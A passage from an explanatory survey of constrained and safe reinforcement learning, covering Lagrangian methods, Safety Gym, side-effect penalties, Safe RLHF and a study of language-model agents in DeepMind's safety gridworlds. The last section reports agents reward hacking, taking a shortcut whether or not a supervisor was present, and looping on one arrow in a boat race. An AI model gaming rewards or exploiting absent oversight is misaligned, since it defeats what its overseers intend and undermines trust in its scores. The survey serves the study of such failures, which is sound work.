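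The result wasn't entirely new. Chow and colleagues had already credited it to Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The 2019 paper gave a proof for continuous states and actions and extended it to policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the loss is at most

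(B₀ + |λ| · B) · ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the constraint signals, and |λ| is the sum of the optimal prices for slightly tighter constraints. With B₀ = B = |λ| = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, on a scale where the total reward can reach 100. The group conceded that most networks in use don't meet this requirement, since they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action.

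They also proved that repeated updates to the penalty weight approach the optimal value if the learning algorithm nearly solves the problem at each weight. They illustrated this on a grid where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer one crosses a safe bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when a planner solved each problem exactly, and closed more slowly with a single learning update per weight. With a very coarse representation of the map, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

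### The right price may not identify the right policy

A zero gap means that the Lagrangian method finds the best achievable value. It doesn't follow that it finds a policy that achieves it. Suppose an agent chooses between action A, with reward 1 and cost 1, and action B, with neither, and the budget for expected cost is 0.5. If p is the probability of A, both the expected reward and the expected cost are p, so the best permitted policy has p = 0.5. The Lagrangian score, now a reward to maximise, is

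p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ.

When λ is below 1, the agent should always choose A, which exceeds the budget. When λ is above 1, it should always choose B, which earns no reward. The optimal λ is 1, where the score is 0.5. This equals the best permitted reward, so there is no duality gap. But every policy scores 0.5 at this λ, including the one that always chooses A.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such ties are probably widespread. An ordinary MDP always has a non-random optimal policy, whereas a CMDP often requires a random one. If only a random policy is optimal for the CMDP, it must tie with a non-random policy at the optimal Lagrange multipliers. In their example, an agent must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third region. All policies tie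 at the optimal multipliers for this problem.

Their remedy is to treat the multiplier λ as part of the state. During training, the agent learns how to act at many different values of λ. After training, λ continues to change, rising when the agent violates a constraint and falling when it satisfies the constraint with room to spare. In the example with A and B, suppose that λ changes at each step by 0.1 times the difference between the cost and 0.5. Starting from λ = 0, the agent chooses A 20 times in a row, which brings λ to 1. It then alternates between A and B, so the average cost approaches 0.5.

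Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that their method's long-run average meets every constraint with probability 1 and that its average reward comes close to the optimum. They tested it on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the guarantee applies only to the whole trajectory, so any single policy used along the way may violate the constraints. This is acceptable for a patrol robot that can make up for lost time, but the guarantee is much less useful when a single early choice could destroy the machine.

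The zero duality gap also depends on having one correct model. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that must meet their constraints under the worst model in a given set. In their counterexample, the agent earns its reward in one state, but a constraint requires it to spend time in another. One action may move it to the second state, with a probability known only to lie in some range. The move usually succeeds in the worst case for the reward but usually fails in the worst case for the constraint. Each policy therefore has two worst-case models, so a single occupation measure can't describe it, and the curve of reward against constraint is not concave.

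With a discount factor of 0.5, a success probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and a required constraint value of 0.1, their formulas give 1.727 for the best permitted policy and 1.755 for the best Lagrange multiplier. The gap is small, but it disproves the general theorem. Ma and colleagues noted that a Lagrangian algorithm might find the best policy despite a gap, and that a 2024 paper had proved that the gap is zero for a different class of policies.

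### Safety Gym

By 2019, each group was testing its algorithms on its own tasks, which made the results hard to compare. OpenAI released Safety Gym that year to provide a common set. Ray, Achiam and Amodei presented it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they also proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. The paper wasn't part of the NeurIPS main conference, but it tested the same methods at a much larger scale than the grids.

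Researchers who favoured constraints argued that a designer can state a safety limit in advance but can't work out which penalty will produce it. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy may still allow unsafe behaviour during training. They also expected separate safety costs to be easier to reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

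Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each can move to a goal, press buttons or push a box. There are 18 environments with hazards, such as fragile vases and moving objects, and 9 without. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In the main tests, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe interaction added 1 to the episode's cost, and the cost budget was 25.

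Ray and colleagues added Lagrangian prices to TRPO and to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another widely used algorithm, and compared both versions with CPO. The following averages cover all 18 environments, on a scale where PPO without constraints scores 1:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget after training | Average cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
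| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget, while CPO kept more of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This contradicted the 2017 paper on CPO. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that the new environments were harder than those it was first tested in. Hostility to CPO is an unlikely explanation, because Ray's coauthor Achiam had led the work on it. The comparison isn't final because the group tuned the settings by hand, used three random seeds per environment and left out a failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments.

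In these results, Lagrangian methods were fairly reliable by the end of training, but the earlier complaint concerned their behavior during training, when they still did about a quarter as much damage as unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard model-free agents without a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. Their experiments did not include the Lyapunov method of 2018.

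Constraining the agents for safety also greatly reduced their performance. On the six Doggo environments, PPO with a Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0, and TRPO with a Lagrangian had 0.054. The constrained methods could steer the simpler robots safely, but none could get Doggo to move both well and safely, even though standard algorithms could teach it to walk.

### Other NeurIPS papers of 2019 and 2020

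In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2019), Yu, Yang and colleagues introduced an algorithm that replaces the objective and the constraint with simple convex approximations at each step and solves the resulting problem. It doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. They proved that it converges to a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the policy to first order, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. On a control task with 15 state variables, the algorithm needed about 2,000 iterations on average, against 7,500 for a Lagrangian method, and reached almost the same objective value. They stated that it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

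At NeurIPS 2020, Ding, Zhang and colleagues analysed Lagrangian updates in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than the parameters. According to Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the method meets the constraints and approaches the best reward on average over time, but the policy at any given step may not be close to optimal.

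*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) used an automatic teacher to keep the learner safe during training. When the learner gets close to danger, the teacher activates one of several reset controllers, which bring the learner back to safety. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task. It learns which controllers to use, and when, from the progress of earlier learners. In two simulated environments, this produced safe and efficient training programmes.

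## Safe reinforcement learning and AI alignment, 2016–2026

The methods described so far all start from a limit that an engineer has written down, such as a maximum slope or a budget for unsafe steps. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people actually want, doubt that anyone can write down every such limit. The two fields still shared authors, test problems, a conference and the term "safe exploration".

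### One of five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways a machine-learning system can cause an accident. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect) or disable its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Some judgements, such as whether a stray phone belongs to someone, need a person, but asking one every time is impractical (scalable oversight). The other two problems can occur even when the objective is correct. Habits the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift), and while it is still learning to mop, it may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration).

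Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five. They described six approaches to it, several of which match papers in the earlier sections:

- optimise a measure that gives more weight to rare disasters, as CVaR does
- learn from expert demonstrations, which reduces the need to explore
- explore in a simulator, then behave more cautiously in the real world
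- explore freely inside a region where the agent can recover from even the worst action
- allow only actions from which a trusted policy can recover, as in the 2017 pendulum experiment
- ask a person before taking a risky action

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) explained why hard-coded protections are not always enough. A robot helicopter can have a built-in rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to anticipate.

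The NIPS papers partly answered this objection. With SafeMDP, an engineer specifies the steepest safe slope instead of writing a rule for each crater. But the engineer still has to know that steep slopes are the danger. In a more complex setting, the list of limits could become as hard to complete as the list of emergency rules.

The fields had other links besides the citation by Berkenkamp and colleagues. Chow and colleagues cited *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test problems from DeepMind, as a motivation for their 2018 grid experiments. Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2016 agenda and the Safety Gym paper. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote the 2012 paper on safe exploration and the CPO paper, as well as one of the alignment papers at NIPS 2017.

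### Specification and robustness

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, makes the difference between the fields precise with test environments for eight safety problems, on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent usually earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. It sees this reward, R, but the researchers score it with a hidden performance function, R\*, which measures what they actually want.

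Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem when R and R\* are identical, because the objective is right but the agent may fail to meet it safely. They call it a specification problem when the two differ. Safe exploration is a robustness problem. In that test, the agent has to cross an island without touching the water, and the designers give it the quantity to constrain, its distance from the nearest water, as extra information.

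The test for side effects is a specification problem. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The agent earns more visible reward by taking the short route, but R\* subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner.

A constrained algorithm could handle this if an engineer defined a cost for boxes in corners, but then the engineer, not the algorithm, would have solved the specification problem. Leike and colleagues called explicitly listing such constraints "both labor-intensive and brittle". They wanted a general method that would also protect things nobody had thought to list. The two standard learning agents they tested had no such method. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward but scored poorly on R\* in the specification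 problems.

With constraints, the engineer doesn't have to decide how much reward to subtract for damage, which was a large part of the case for Safety Gym, but still has to decide what counts as damage.

### Learning what people want

Two papers at NIPS 2017 treated the objective itself as something to learn. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, replaced the given reward with human judgements. A person compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward function that predicts these choices. If its total reward is r₁ for one clip and r₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

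exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If the learned reward totals 2 for one clip and 1 for another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73%. The agent trains on this reward while people continue to compare new clips. The method helps when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it. It doesn't make exploration safe, because people can only mark down a dangerous action after the agent has tried it.

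*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward only as evidence about the true one. Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a rover while thinking of a desert with sand and rock. The reward doesn't mention ice, so a literal reading makes ice neutral. But the engineer had no reason to mention ice even if it were harmful, because the desert had none. The method therefore infers a range of possible true rewards, some of which make ice very bad, and a cautious planner drives around it.

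An agent that avoids harmful new states in this way also avoids beneficial ones, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues pointed out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020).

### Side effects at NeurIPS 2020

Krakovna and colleagues called safe exploration a learning problem and avoiding side effects a reward design problem. They used the 2015 CVaR paper as an example. Penalising risk can stop a robot from getting trapped or damaged, because either would lower its reward, but it gives the robot no incentive to avoid breaking a vase if its reward doesn't account for the vase.

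One possible remedy is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state, much as SafeMDP requires a way back. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Once it has broken one, it can no longer return to its starting state, so it loses no further reward for reversibility if it sets the kitchen on fire.

Krakovna and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each task is to reach some goal state. A task scores γⁿ if the agent could reach its goal in n steps, where γ is the discount factor, and zero if the agent can no longer reach it. The agent receives an extra reward based on the average score over all the tasks. Breaking a vase lowers this average because every task that needs an intact vase becomes impossible.

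The extra reward can make the agent interfere with other people. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the customer eats it, the agent can't do any future task that involves the dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with an imaginary one that does nothing. If the imaginary agent would need n′ steps to reach the goal, then in an environment without chance the task counts for

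min(γⁿ, γⁿ′).

The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so tasks that need it don't count, whether or not the agent interferes. With this correction, an exact version of the method caused no side effects and no interference in the four grid environments where it could run. On a larger puzzle, a neural-network version reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04 per episode. The method needs a sensible definition of doing nothing, which isn't always obvious.

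Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a related idea in much larger worlds. Their method, Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), gives the agent an unrelated extra goal and estimates how well it could pursue that goal after each action. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward:

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|.

Here Q is the best total score the agent could still achieve on the extra goal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q is 10 after doing nothing and 7 after destroying an object, then at λ = 0.1 the penalty for destroying it is 0.3 points. The idea is that an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue one goal probably affects many others, including the ones people care about.

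The test environment was SafeLife, a game in which cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating grey cells, while the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green ones. AUP's extra goal came from a network that compressed what the agent saw into a single number, so nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. In the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of ordinary PPO with 39% of its side effects. It was less effective in other tasks. In one, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and a simple penalty for changing the initial state did much better.

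Turner and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning to avoid side effects. They expected their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), to be compatible with safe reinforcement learning, and Krakovna and colleagues also suggested combining the two kinds of method.

### What safe exploration should mean

Some alignment researchers questioned the term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *January 2020 Newsletter* recommended "Safe Exploration and Corrigibility", an essay by its researcher Evan Hubinger on how exploration in deep reinforcement learning had changed. (Corrigibility is a system's openness to correction by people.) Older methods such as ε-greedy explore by a fixed rule, whereas in many newer ones the policy learns how to explore.

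Hubinger worried that such an agent would explore only to serve the goal it had already learned. Suppose a rover trains where a beacon stands beside every rock it should collect, and it learns to look for beacons. On new terrain, exploration will make it better at finding beacons, but it has no reason to check whether its operators wanted the rocks. The algorithms in the previous sections don't address this problem, because they take the objective as given.

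Participants in the debate also distinguished two kinds of exploration. A rover that climbs a hill to find the best route for its current mission is exploring within an episode, which ordinary reward already encourages. A rover that drives along the rim of a crater so that its next version will know more is exploring across episodes. This can lower the reward of the current mission, so the training algorithm has to encourage it explicitly. Safe exploration researchers mainly try to limit the damage from this second kind. The distinction is less clear if an agent keeps learning after its release, as people do throughout their lives.

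Machine-learning researchers often define safe exploration as learning without making even accidental mistakes. Hubinger doubted that this definition is meaningful. To an engineer, an accident could be any unintended failure, which covers most of AI safety. To an agent with goals of its own, it would be a failure to achieve those goals, and preventing that only makes the agent more capable. But the engineer's definition is clear enough for current systems. A company that wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions knows what a collision is and can guide the training accordingly.

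Hubinger regarded constraints as part of the objective, written in a different form. On this view, constrained optimisation is largely a way to specify goals. Safety Gym involves both specification and exploration. Its cost budget defines acceptable behaviour, and Ray and colleagues also counted the cost over all of training, which measures the damage done while the agent learned.

### Cost budgets for language models

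Developers later applied the 2017 preference method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single reward has to combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so developers again have to decide how heavily to penalize harm.

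In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their judgements are used to train a reward model and a cost model, respectively. The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the constrained MDPs of 2018 and 2019. According to *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), Safe RLHF reduces harmful output more effectively than standard RLHF without a significant loss of helpfulness.

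For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word), and the cost measures harm such as toxicity. The main complaint about the Lagrangian method, that policies can be unsafe during training, matters less here. A robot with an unsafe intermediate policy can hit someone, but a chatbot's bad answers during training usually reach only the scoring program. This changes if the model can act on real systems while it learns.

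Stability certificates did not carry over to conversational models, because a conversation has no resting point to which it should return, so a region of attraction has no obvious counterpart. SafeMDP and conversation both combine known transitions with an unknown safety value, but SafeMDP relies on similar states having similar safety values. That assumption can fail in text, where adding the word "not" to a sentence can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one.

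A limit on average cost can also be met despite rare, severe harms, which is the weakness CVaR was meant to address. In Safe RLHF, harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. If 99 answers cost −1 each and one costs 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the CVaR at the 1% level is 50. Chua and colleagues include CVaR in their framework and argue that even infrequent dangerous outputs are unacceptable.

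A more basic difficulty is that the cost model is itself a guess about what people consider harmful. If C is the true cost of an answer and Ĉ is the model's estimate, then

E[C] = E[Ĉ] + E[C − Ĉ].

Training controls only the first term on the right. It can also increase the second, because it favours helpful-looking answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. The difference between R and R\* therefore also appears in the constraint. Chua and colleagues argue that constraints reduce reward hacking because the algorithm penalises gaining reward by breaking them, but this applies only to violations that the cost model detects. They also warn that reward models can score answers on tone or length rather than quality, and a cost model trained on similar judgements could make similar errors.

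They propose learning the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, because they consider it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows all the constraints in advance. One of their bad examples is a chatbot that names Berlin as the capital of France and then insults the user. This example contains two faults, so the learner needs other examples to tell them apart. In a small text-based navigation game, the method led to fewer violations when the danger zones changed. Applying the learned constraints to a small language model, a distilled version of BERT, reduced violations to zero. These results support the basic idea, but the tests were much narrower than the range of harms a chatbot could cause.

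### The Gridworlds with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave DeepMind's 2017 environments to language models as text. The models saw the grid and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the safety rules. The study tested four models from 2025 over 100 episodes each. The following average scores are for two of them:

| Task | GPT-5-mini: visible reward | GPT-5-mini: hidden score | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: visible reward | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden score |
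|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island (safe exploration) | 45.98 | same | 45.45 | same |
| Changed layout (distributional shift) | −34.12 | same | −6.54 | same |
| Absent supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

All four models nearly solved the island task, which was closest to the NIPS papers on safe exploration. They did much worse when the layout changed, so robustness overall remained a problem. In the absent-supervisor task, taking a shortcut brings a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

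A good score didn't always reflect good judgement. In a task with an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it didn't resist being shut down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an object to collect.

The missing instructions explain some of the failures. In the boat race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They emphasise that this was well below the 48.42 that the Thinking version scored without being told. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models.

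Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth, but their hidden score was near 0. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, because the models settled on stepping back and forth before they had tried a full lap. In the absent-supervisor task, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of outcome.

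More exploration might not have helped, though. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of only 24 for completing laps, so the two strategies earn nearly the same visible reward. In the other task, the shortcut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is absent, so an agent that had tried every route would still take it.
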